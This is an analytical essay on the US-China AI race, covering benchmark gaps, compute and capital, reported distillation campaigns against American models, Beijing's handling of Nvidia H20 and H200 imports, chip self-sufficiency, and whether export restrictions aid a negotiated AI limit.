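Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows a similar split. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), reports that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. British and American government testers looked only at cyber-attacks and found a wide gap (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). In a test using 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome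 browser, K3 failed to run its own code on the target with any of them, while the best American models succeeded with 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so a model well behind the frontier can be dangerous.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). That percentage does not show how many months China would need to close the gap.

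Even a careful index has a wide margin of error for a single model. Epoch AI gave Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, a score of 145, with a plausible range of 140 to 153. OpenAI's o3 had passed 145 five months before that release. A score of 140 would put Qwen3-Max about nine months behind American models, while 153 would put it ahead of every American model then available. An average over many models is more reliable.

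The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models that don't reason this way have improved by only 6 points a year. A seven-month lag is a gap of about 8 points at the faster rate and 3.5 at the slower one.

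Since January, for example, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of only four months but 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the usual rate. This is probably because models improve in jumps. An open model can match a closed one from four months ago just as a much better closed model comes out.

### The missing comparison

Graylin argues that withholding chips does not preserve the American lead, because China's lag shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its restrictions. The earlier and later figures may come from different kinds of tests. But even if the lag had held steady at Epoch AI's average of seven months, his objection would still matter, because many supporters of the restrictions hoped the lag would grow.

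The lag alone cannot show whether restrictions work. That depends on how far behind China would be if it could buy all the American chips it could afford. Suppose China's lag fell from 14 months to seven with the restrictions, but would have fallen to two without them. The restrictions would have added five months to the lag, although someone who looked only at the record might see that it had halved and conclude that they had failed. Now suppose China would have been seven months behind in any case, because its developers could not afford more chips. The restrictions would then have achieved nothing, although the record would be the same.

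While the restrictions tightened, Chinese investors put more money into AI, developers found more efficient methods, and American models became good enough to be worth copying. Nvidia chips that Chinese companies had bought before the bans also kept working. Any of these could have shortened the lag even as the restrictions lengthened it.

If the frontier speeds up and the follower stays seven months behind, the follower must have sped up too. In the simple spillover model described earlier, the follower always ends up matching the leader's speed, so the lasting effect of a restriction is a longer lag.

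Nobody can observe how Chinese developers would do without restrictions, so better evidence has to come from how they behave, what they pay for and go without, and what happens when an input suddenly becomes harder to get.

### Chips

Chinese developers have trained strong models with little compute. The figures below are from Epoch AI, which considers its compute estimates for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative.

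| Model | Released | Calculations in training | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

Kimi K2 Thinking used a fifth of the compute of GPT-4, a model more than two years older, and scored 19 points higher. It also came within about two points of Grok 4 with less than 1% of Grok 4's compute. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of its compute. One could conclude from these comparisons that compute hardly matters.

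That conclusion goes too far. The estimates cover training the finished model but leave out earlier experiments. A follower can also skip many of the leader's failed experiments because it can see which approaches worked. A model that cost little to train can still need many chips once customers start using it.

The way Chinese developers work suggests compute is scarce. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (Chan, 2026), written evidence to Congress, describes several methods they use to save it. Many of their models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to store its numbers in 4 bits instead of the more usual 16, which cuts the memory those numbers need by three-quarters. American developers use similar methods, but Chan says efficiency is much more central to Chinese research, "largely out of necessity".

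Customers have noticed the shortage too. In July 2025, a few days after launching Kimi K2, Moonshot publicly admitted that the model was running very slowly, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a launch to avoid the same problem. A year later, Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers to K3. Slow service shows that Moonshot had customers it could not serve, but it is only weak evidence about the effect of export restrictions, because American companies limit heavy users as well.

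Renting chips abroad is stronger evidence of a shortage, since companies with enough chips at home would have little reason to rent so many overseas. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, that ByteDance was a top customer of the American cloud companies Oracle and Google. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Some of this capacity presumably serves TikTok and other products outside China. But Moonshot uses rented chips for training, and a person who knows its operations told Reuters that the capacity available in China could not replace what it rents overseas.

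Washington is not the only cause of the shortage, since Beijing has held back imports of the H200 that American law allowed.

### Money

Chinese developers would have less compute than American ones even without export restrictions, because they have less money. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, which is less than a quarter of what Microsoft spent in 2025.

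By a rough calculation, money alone might explain about half of the lead that the United States gets from compute. Microsoft spends about 4.5 times as much as Alibaba, or a little over two doublings. ChinaTalk estimates that each doubling of compute is worth about three months, so a compute gap of that size would give the richer side a lead of six or seven months. ChinaTalk puts the actual American advantage in compute at 16 to 1, or four doublings, which would be worth about a year at the same rate. The comparison is crude, because both companies' spending covers more than AI training and neither company represents its whole country.

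American companies can also raise money more easily because their higher valuations let them sell small stakes for large sums. In January 2026 Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, less than a third of Apple's value, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. CSIS partly blames Chinese industrial policy for these low valuations. The state often subsidises a whole industry, which attracts more competitors and lowers profits, and investors cannot tell how long the support will last. Its main example is electric cars, where total profits fell by a third between 2017 and 2024 as competition increased. Profits in Chinese AI could easily fall in the same way, since the industry has dozens of developers and very low prices.

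By the middle of 2026, however, the best-known start-ups had little trouble finding investors. Z.ai's revenue was only $105 million in 2025, but its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January to $65 billion in July, according to CAISI. At that price, selling new shares worth 5% of the company would raise more than $3 billion, about 30 times its 2025 revenue. It was also planning a second listing in Shanghai. But companies that lose money depend on investors' enthusiasm, which can disappear quickly.

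Moonshot seems to have had the money for chips it could not get. The Business Times, citing The Information, reports that in November the company scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. That price was small for a company that investors valued at $50 billion, so the new American rule on remote access is a more likely reason for scrapping the deal.

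Still, a chip shortage also strains budgets by raising prices. After the price of H200 servers in mainland China tripled, a fixed budget bought a third as many. Chan attributes the compute shortage to both restrictions and limited capital, which seems right. Money probably mattered more when Chinese start-ups were raising much smaller sums, but in late 2026 the supply of good chips looks like the tighter limit for companies such as Moonshot.

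### What the answers of American models are worth

Distillation saves a follower both compute and time in post-training. Suppose a developer wants its model to learn to solve hard programming problems, and the model currently succeeds once in 100 attempts. The developer has to generate about 100 answers to get one worth learning from. If an American model succeeds half the time, the developer needs to ask it only about twice to get a good answer, and can then reuse that answer. A former Alibaba engineer made much the same point to Reuters for an investigation that drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents (NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*).

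The amounts of data can be small. In one project that NDTV describes, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models further.

Even larger distillation campaigns produce far less data than pretraining uses. Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation. If each produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 200 billion, spread over several companies. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 74 times as many. At the $15 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for a mid-range model, the answers would have cost about $3 million. Distillation therefore cannot replace pretraining, but it gives a developer very good post-training material for little money.

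American security agencies say that the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for training V3 omits the true cost of the data it got through distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). DeepSeek calculated its figure by multiplying 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and said that it excluded earlier research and experiments. The price of any distilled answers would probably have added little. Distillation instead saves a follower the far larger sum that an American company spent to build a model capable of giving those answers.

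Distillation works best on tasks that the American model can already do, so it helps a follower approach the frontier more than pass it. The developer still needs a capable model of its own to train, and chips to train it on. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. Graylin doubts the American explanation because researchers in China now publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. That is good evidence that Chinese developers could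 make progress by themselves, but it does not show what they used to train a particular model. Chan's view that distillation helps only up to a point fits the figures above better than Washington's view does.

### Accusations and denials

American companies have complained about distillation since early 2025, when DeepSeek became famous and OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of it. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of it in early 2026. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of using thousands of fraudulent accounts. VOA reported that OpenAI later said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and had linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

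In September 2026 the US government made the accusation official when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said it had significantly reduced the time and money the companies needed to train a frontier model. They also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

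US authorities claimed that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable to train Kimi K3, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 in early June and Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July, so Fable's answers could have helped with K3's post-training but hardly with its pretraining. Moonshot had already said in July that K3's gains came from changes in its architecture. Both accounts could be partly true, since Moonshot could have changed the architecture and also trained K3 on Fable's answers.

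China rejected the agencies' accusation as "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A spokesman for its embassy in Washington called it a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry. Chinese regulators had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with American officials in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments, NDTV reports.

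The Chinese officials were right that the technique is standard. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used output from OpenAI's models to train its own. The American complaint is that Chinese developers lacked permission, since OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. Both companies gain commercially if the public believes that Chinese rivals are copying them. A count of suspicious exchanges also does not show how much a model improved, but large developers are unlikely to have collected so many answers without benefiting.

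### Blocking as a commercial measure

OpenAI and Anthropic now look for signs of distillation, close the accounts involved, and share information about suspected campaigns with Google. The American agencies have also suggested that companies check customers' identities more carefully and show suspicious users less of a model's reasoning.

A company that takes these measures will block some honest customers, and answers that show less of the reasoning behind them are less useful to scientists and programmers. The company has good reason to accept some of these drawbacks to protect an expensive model, so blocking is likely to last as long as it expects to lose more from copying than from annoyed customers.

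The main weakness of blocking distillation is that every company with a good model has to take part. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that when answers from Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to get, the company began distilling from the latest models by Google and Meta. The blocking then sets Moonshot back only by the difference in quality between those models and Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Meta also plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which will let anyone run the model on their own machines and collect its answers without Meta knowing.

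### The delays of November 2026

A Reuters report in The Business Times on 26 November 2026 gave the first detailed account of how these pressures were affecting two Chinese developers.

Two people familiar with the matter said Z.ai's GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, had missed its November date. One said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.ai then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same person thought the new American rule on remote access could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, based on a model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

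Moonshot had been releasing a major model every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 that July. A person familiar with its operations said the company expected this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas compute. The same person estimated that Kimi K4 might not appear until around mid-2027. A second person said safeguards against distillation had already slowed Moonshot's work, and that the company was trying harder to rent chips in Europe and planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

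| | Slowdown already reported | Delay forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Safeguards against distillation | New rule on remote access |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 missed its November date, partly for this reason | GLM-5.5 slips from year-end to the first quarter of 2027 or later |
| Moonshot | Slower development, by an unknown amount | A year or more between major models; K4 around mid-2027 |

The new rule can hardly explain why GLM-5.5 missed its November date, because the rule took effect only on the 19th, when the model should have been nearly finished. If Z.ai had released it by the end of the year, the delay would have been a month or two, and blocked distillation was only part of the cause. Kimi K4 was not late, since Moonshot's usual schedule would bring it out in January 2027. A release in the middle of that year would be about six months late.

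Moonshot's forecast also describes the worst case, the loss of all its overseas compute. The rule allows data centres to rent a limited amount to Chinese companies without a licence, and some operators may get permission to supply more. If the interval between models depended on compute alone, a doubling of the interval would mean that Moonshot gets about half its compute from abroad. In practice it also depends on research, data and commercial timing.

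The account rests entirely on a few anonymous people, and neither company answered Reuters' questions. Large training runs are often late for ordinary technical reasons, and an employee may prefer to blame Washington or Anthropic. A source might also exaggerate the harm to persuade Beijing to help or Washington to relent. But both companies have investors who will not welcome news of delays, which makes the account somewhat more believable.

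A week later VOA published Chan's and Triolo's assessments. Chan expects blocked distillation to affect some developers sooner, because they use distilled data in post-training for the smaller updates between flagship models. He thinks limits on remote access will do more harm to the large pretraining runs that new flagships require. Z.ai's experience doesn't quite fit the first prediction, since its smaller update came out while its flagship was late. But flagships need post-training too, and nobody outside Z.ai knows whether GLM-5.4 would have been better if it had been trained on more answers from American models.

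Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on this. Chan expects developers that have already adapted to Chinese chips to have a head start. He thinks the gap with American models will widen at first, but the switch to Chinese chips could eventually leave China less exposed to foreign restrictions.

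The rule may also provide some of the missing evidence about chips, because it affects some developers much more than others. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than their competitors do, while safeguards against distillation affect all of them. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind DeepSeek and Z.ai in 2027, the most likely reason will be the loss of overseas chips. If all four slow down, blocked distillation would be a better explanation, unless investors have also lost enthusiasm. If DeepSeek keeps up its pace on Huawei's chips, China's lag may hardly grow, even if Kimi K4 is very late.

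## Whether Beijing lets companies follow commercial incentives

A Chinese developer that loses access to chips it rents in Malaysia would normally want to buy chips to use at home. For most of 2026, American law let some Chinese developers buy Nvidia's H200, but the Chinese government kept most of those chips out. Any policy that works through commerce can meet the same obstacle, because a better product or a lower price can influence a Chinese company only if Beijing lets it respond. Nvidia's attempts to sell the H20 and then the H200 in China are the closest thing to a test of how much Beijing allows.

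### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which effectively stopped the sales. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for chips and parts it could no longer sell. In July the administration promised to grant licences after all. In August it added the condition that Nvidia and its competitor AMD pay the US government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

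By then Beijing had begun to discourage purchases. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip had a "back door" that could reveal its location or shut it down. Nvidia said it did not. The suspicion had some basis, since members of Congress had proposed a law requiring exported AI chips to report their location. In August officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Colette Kress, its finance chief, said expected orders had not come because of geopolitics and Chinese competition.

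It is often hard to tell whether a company or an official made a decision. Nvidia launched a weaker chip for China, the RTX 6000D, in mid-2025, and some large companies declined to order it. According to *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* in The Indian Express, buyers thought it too expensive for what it could do and hoped Washington would eventually allow something better. But in September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the chip and cancel their orders. Both accounts may be true, and either would explain the poor sales.

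### The H200 in 2026

In December 2025, after meeting Xi, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The conditions included independent testing in the United States and a 25% tariff on chips that entered the country on their way to China (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). Washington approved ten buyers, each limited to 75,000 chips according to *From Chips to LLMs* (Kumar and Sahu, 2026).

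In January 2026, the month BIS published the new licensing policy, Beijing instructed agents to block H200 imports and told companies not to buy the chip unless they had to. On 22 April, according to Kumar and Sahu, Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s in China because Beijing would not let companies buy them.

Exports were still minimal in July. That month, according to CNA, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of chips for training. Beijing wanted them to use Chinese processors first for inference (running finished models). The approvals might cover fewer than 200,000 chips in total. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company was understood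 to have an American licence for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

By early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong. On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping H200s or similar licensed chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The US government had announced its remote-access rule the day before.

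A shortage of American licences evidently did not limit the trade before November. Washington licensed nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee data in *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*, an article on the Romanian news site Ziare.com. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s entered the mainland under licence, which would be fewer than one in 20 of the chips licensed. The decision was expensive for China. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion, and Chinese developers badly needed them.

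### Why Beijing held the chips back

The Chinese ministries responsible did not answer Reuters' questions, so outsiders have to infer Beijing's motive from its actions. Four explanations are plausible, and each suggests a different way to persuade China to import more.

| Explanation | What should increase imports |
|---|---|
| Beijing puts self-sufficiency above speed | Little, except for work that Chinese chips cannot do |
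| Beijing is bargaining | An American concession on something else |
| Beijing doubts that supply will last | A guarantee of supply that it believes |
| The chips are not worth the price | A lower price or a better chip |

Price explains very little about demand for the H200, which companies wanted even as its unofficial price soared, but it helps explain demand for the RTX 6000D. The 6000D's successor, the RTX PRO 5500, performs about as well, yet by October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, having largely given up hope of better chips, had ordered more than 3 million of them at about $11,400 each. The Indian Express reports that Nvidia warned partners to expect only 5% to 10% of what they had requested. Buyers who expect so little have good reason to order far more than they need. The $35 billion total may therefore greatly exaggerate Chinese demand, but the change in attitude since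 2025 looks like an ordinary response to scarcity.

Beijing had good reason to doubt that supply would last. Washington banned the H20, then allowed it again three months later with a charge, and Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 less than a year after Trump approved it. But a buyer that expects a cut-off usually stocks up first. Doubt about supply explains why Beijing would not want developers to build their systems around Nvidia's software, but not why it left hundreds of thousands of useful chips in storage.

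Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* gives the bargaining explanation some support, since it describes the H200 scheme as an agreement the two governments negotiated. Beijing might have been holding out for something more valuable, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or easier access to chipmaking machines. Chips stored in Hong Kong suit this tactic because Beijing can let them in quickly. But Reuters' sources mentioned no Chinese demand, and the report attributes the delay to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology.

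The goal of self-sufficiency best fits Beijing's decisions. Beijing still allowed some imports for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, but tried to keep inference for Chinese suppliers. It required ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their H200s abroad, which protected Huawei's home market while still letting both companies use the chips. EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* (2026) summarises a commentary by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, which similarly argues that Beijing wants Nvidia out of the Chinese market eventually but needs its chips for now.

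Beijing's treatment of the RTX PRO 5500 should provide better evidence. Nvidia plans to begin commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027, and Chinese companies want the cards mainly for inference. The self-sufficiency explanation will look much stronger if Beijing blocks the cards during a severe shortage, and weaker if it lets them in freely, since it would then give up some of the market it had tried to reserve for Chinese chips. If Beijing released the Hong Kong chips soon after an American concession, that would support the bargaining explanation.

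### How many chips China makes

The most common figure for Chinese self-sufficiency in AI chips is 41% in 2025, up from below 10% in 2020. Kumar and Sahu give both numbers without defining self-sufficiency. The 41% matches Chinese chipmakers' share of the domestic market, which is a poor measure of self-sufficiency because it counts weak and strong chips equally. It can also include chips that Chinese companies design but have made in Taiwan or South Korea.

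Domestic chipmakers' market share also rises when imports fall. The research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). IDC's growth rates imply that the other suppliers together shipped about 690,000 in the first half of 2025. If they had shipped the same number in the first half of 2026, their share would still have risen from about 36% to 50%, although China would have received far fewer chips.

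In fact they shipped about 1.33 million, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, so much of the increase was real. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, which gave it 28% of the market. Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Nvidia kept 34%, which seems inconsistent with Huang's claim that American restrictions had cut its share to practically nothing. Licensed H200s cannot explain Nvidia's share, because the first deliveries came in August. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it had counted or whether they included smuggled ones.

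Chinese chips have made the most progress in inference. Before DeepSeek V4 launched, DeepSeek and Huawei worked together to make the model run well on Huawei's chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had adapted their products to it by the end of launch day. Training is harder because thousands of chips must exchange data constantly. Kumar and Sahu say that chips running or training a very large model can spend up to half their time on communication, and that Chinese clusters have slower connections than Nvidia's. They also say that Nvidia's Blackwell chips have about three times the processing power of Huawei's Ascend 950.

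Manufacturing problems limit how far Chinese suppliers can make up for weaker chips by producing more of them. SMIC can make 7-nanometre chips, but Kumar and Sahu put the share of working chips from its 5-nanometre process at only about 20%. At that rate, a silicon wafer with room for 60 chips would produce 12 that work. A factory with a success rate of 80% would get 48 from the same wafer, so each working SMIC chip takes about four times as much material and machine time.

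Chinese chip designers could also order from TSMC or Samsung, but Washington tightened the rules on those orders in November. TSMC has since suspended some advanced orders and generally steered Chinese designers towards processes more than ten years old, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*.

Memory may be just as serious a limit. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT, China's main hope for making high-bandwidth memory, would make enough of it in 2026 for only about 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Huawei shipped about twice that many AI chips of all kinds in six months. It had stockpiled foreign memory before the American ban of December 2024 and has been designing its own. If most of the difference came from the stockpile, Huawei's output could stall when that runs out.

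### Whether restrictions caused the drive for self-sufficiency

China had been trying to make its own chips for decades before Washington restricted AI chips across the whole country in October 2022. This counts against a claim critics of export restrictions often make, that the restrictions pushed China into making its own chips. The government backed a chip factory in Shanghai in the 1990s, and in 2014 it set up a national investment fund for the industry that raised about 139 billion yuan. "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan from 2015, called for China to produce 40% of its core components and materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025.

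Several of today's Chinese AI chipmakers also predate those restrictions. Cambricon started in 2016, Alibaba set up T-Head in 2018, and Huawei launched its first Ascend training chip in 2019. The big Chinese internet companies might well have made their own chips anyway, since Google and Amazon did so without facing a ban.

The earlier policies had achieved little in AI chips by 2020, though, when China supplied less than a tenth of its own needs. Chinese internet companies could usually get better chips from Nvidia and had no commercial reason to help Huawei improve. American restrictions began to change this before 2022. In 2018 Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American parts for several months, which halted much of its business, and in 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List. Private companies could now see that relying on American suppliers was a business risk.

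Washington's two relaxations of its restrictions partly test the claim. If restrictions alone had caused the drive for self-sufficiency, Beijing should have eased off when sales resumed, but it discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025 and blocked the H200 in 2026. This suggests that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency for its own reasons. The evidence is not conclusive, because a government whose supplies have been cut off once may keep preparing for another cutoff even after the restrictions loosen.

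The companies' response to the November 2026 rule is clearer. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. Two people told Reuters that it is now considering moving as much as half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba intends to spend more on T-Head's chips, and ByteDance intends to spend more on its own. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that Chinese experts expected American pressure to speed up the move to domestic chips, and on this point they seem to be right.

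Beijing set the goal of self-sufficiency itself, but restrictions have probably helped Chinese chipmakers find customers sooner while slowing the developers who have to use their chips. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said of the American rule, "It sets everyone back in China." Factories cannot fill the new orders for Chinese chips, and The Straits Times reports that Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment is likely to slow.

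### What companies did for profit

Outside chip imports, Chinese companies have mostly followed commercial incentives. When good chips were scarce at home, they rented them abroad. The historian Miller reports in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract with a data centre in Japan. He says credible estimates put overseas rentals at a fifth of Chinese technology companies' AI compute, and that the share could have reached a third in 2027. The Institute for Progress puts the rental share at 24%, with smuggled chips providing another 22%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*.

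The rentals suited Beijing too, since they gave developers more compute without bringing more Nvidia chips into China, so they are not clear evidence that companies can ignore Beijing. Smuggling is better evidence, because intermediaries brought in small quantities of the H200 by indirect routes while Beijing was withholding approval for it, and someone in China was willing to pay very high prices for them.

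Moonshot and other developers raised their prices when they had more customers than compute, although a government that wanted only the widest possible use of AI might have preferred to keep prices low. Stock listings depend more on official goodwill than pricing does. Z.ai could sell shares in Hong Kong because Chinese regulators let it. In November 2020 regulators halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, by the payments company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin.

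Spending plans may be the best evidence of whether companies are free to follow commercial incentives. Beijing wants data centres and customers for Chinese chips, so it presumably wants the internet companies to keep investing. But one person told Reuters that Tencent was likely to spend less in 2027 than in 2026, and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in November that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Both companies seem to be reconsidering their plans because good chips are hard to get, and there is no sign so far that Beijing has ordered them to make up the shortfall.

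### Where the two governments step in

Beijing overrides companies most clearly at the border, where it decides which foreign chips enter the mainland, how many each company gets and what they are for. It has even stronger control over data centres it funds. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips. Beijing also decides which companies may list their shares and which chatbots the public may use. It seems to let companies choose their model designs, prices, overseas suppliers and investment budgets, although officials can give instructions by telephone without making them public.

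Washington also overrides its companies' commercial incentives. Nvidia wanted to sell Blackwell chips to China, but Trump never agreed. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), though Kress expected other customers to take up the supply. After Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November amid a personal scandal, Trump pressed the board to rehire him and it did, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's job was to comply.

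A chip sale therefore needs permission from both governments, and either can end it at short notice. Beijing has a harder time blocking commercial measures that companies take outside China. If OpenAI cuts its prices in Brazil or Anthropic closes an account it suspects of distillation, Chinese developers lose customers or training data. Beijing can give them money or direct them to Chinese customers, but refusing imports would not make up for the loss.

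## Whether restrictions help or hinder a negotiated limit

Because Washington controls most of the supply of the best AI chips, it could offer them to Beijing in return for a limit on AI. Restrictions might make such a deal more likely, since China has more to gain from it when it is short of chips. They might also make it less likely, because Beijing has faced American restrictions since 2022 and may see any limit Washington proposes as another one.

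### Threats, promises and rewards

Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat has to come with a promise. A man told to stop or be shot will stop only if he believes that stopping will save him. Chip restrictions work the same way. In the invented example below, China loses 4 from a chip shortage and 2 from a limit on AI, after allowing for the benefit of American restraint.

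| American policy | China's result without a limit | China's result with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 10 | 8 |
| Restrictions that end if China accepts a limit | 6 | 8 |
| Restrictions that continue either way | 6 | 4 |

China accepts the limit only if accepting it ends the restrictions. It refuses if there are no restrictions or if they would continue either way. Washington can therefore use restrictions as a bargaining chip only if it is willing to lift them.

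Many supporters of the restrictions don't want to bargain them away. Amodei wants to keep them so that American developers can slow down without losing the lead. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who manages the AI relationship with China, told a House committee that keeping advanced chips from other countries was "very important", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Keeping the restrictions makes sense if the goal is a long lead, but it leaves American negotiators with less to offer.

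The bargaining chip also loses value as Huawei improves. Once China's result without a limit rises from 6 to 8, China no longer gains anything from the deal. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends adding other controls, such as checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud. It also criticizes Washington's policy changes for making it hard for allies to plan. Those changes would worry a Chinese negotiator too.

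Daniel Drezner explained in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) why economic pressure tends to work badly on rivals. A state that expects more disputes with the country sanctioning it fears that conceding will weaken it in the next dispute and encourage further demands. It may therefore refuse to concede even when the sanctions hurt it. An ally has less to fear from conceding, but governments are reluctant to sanction their allies, so they use sanctions most readily against the countries least likely to concede.

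Drezner compared the two Koreas. In the 1970s the United States threatened to reduce its support for South Korea, which then gave up its plan to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for bombs. North Korea resisted American pressure, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its nuclear programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors. China's position is much closer to North Korea's, since it expects years of rivalry with the United States.

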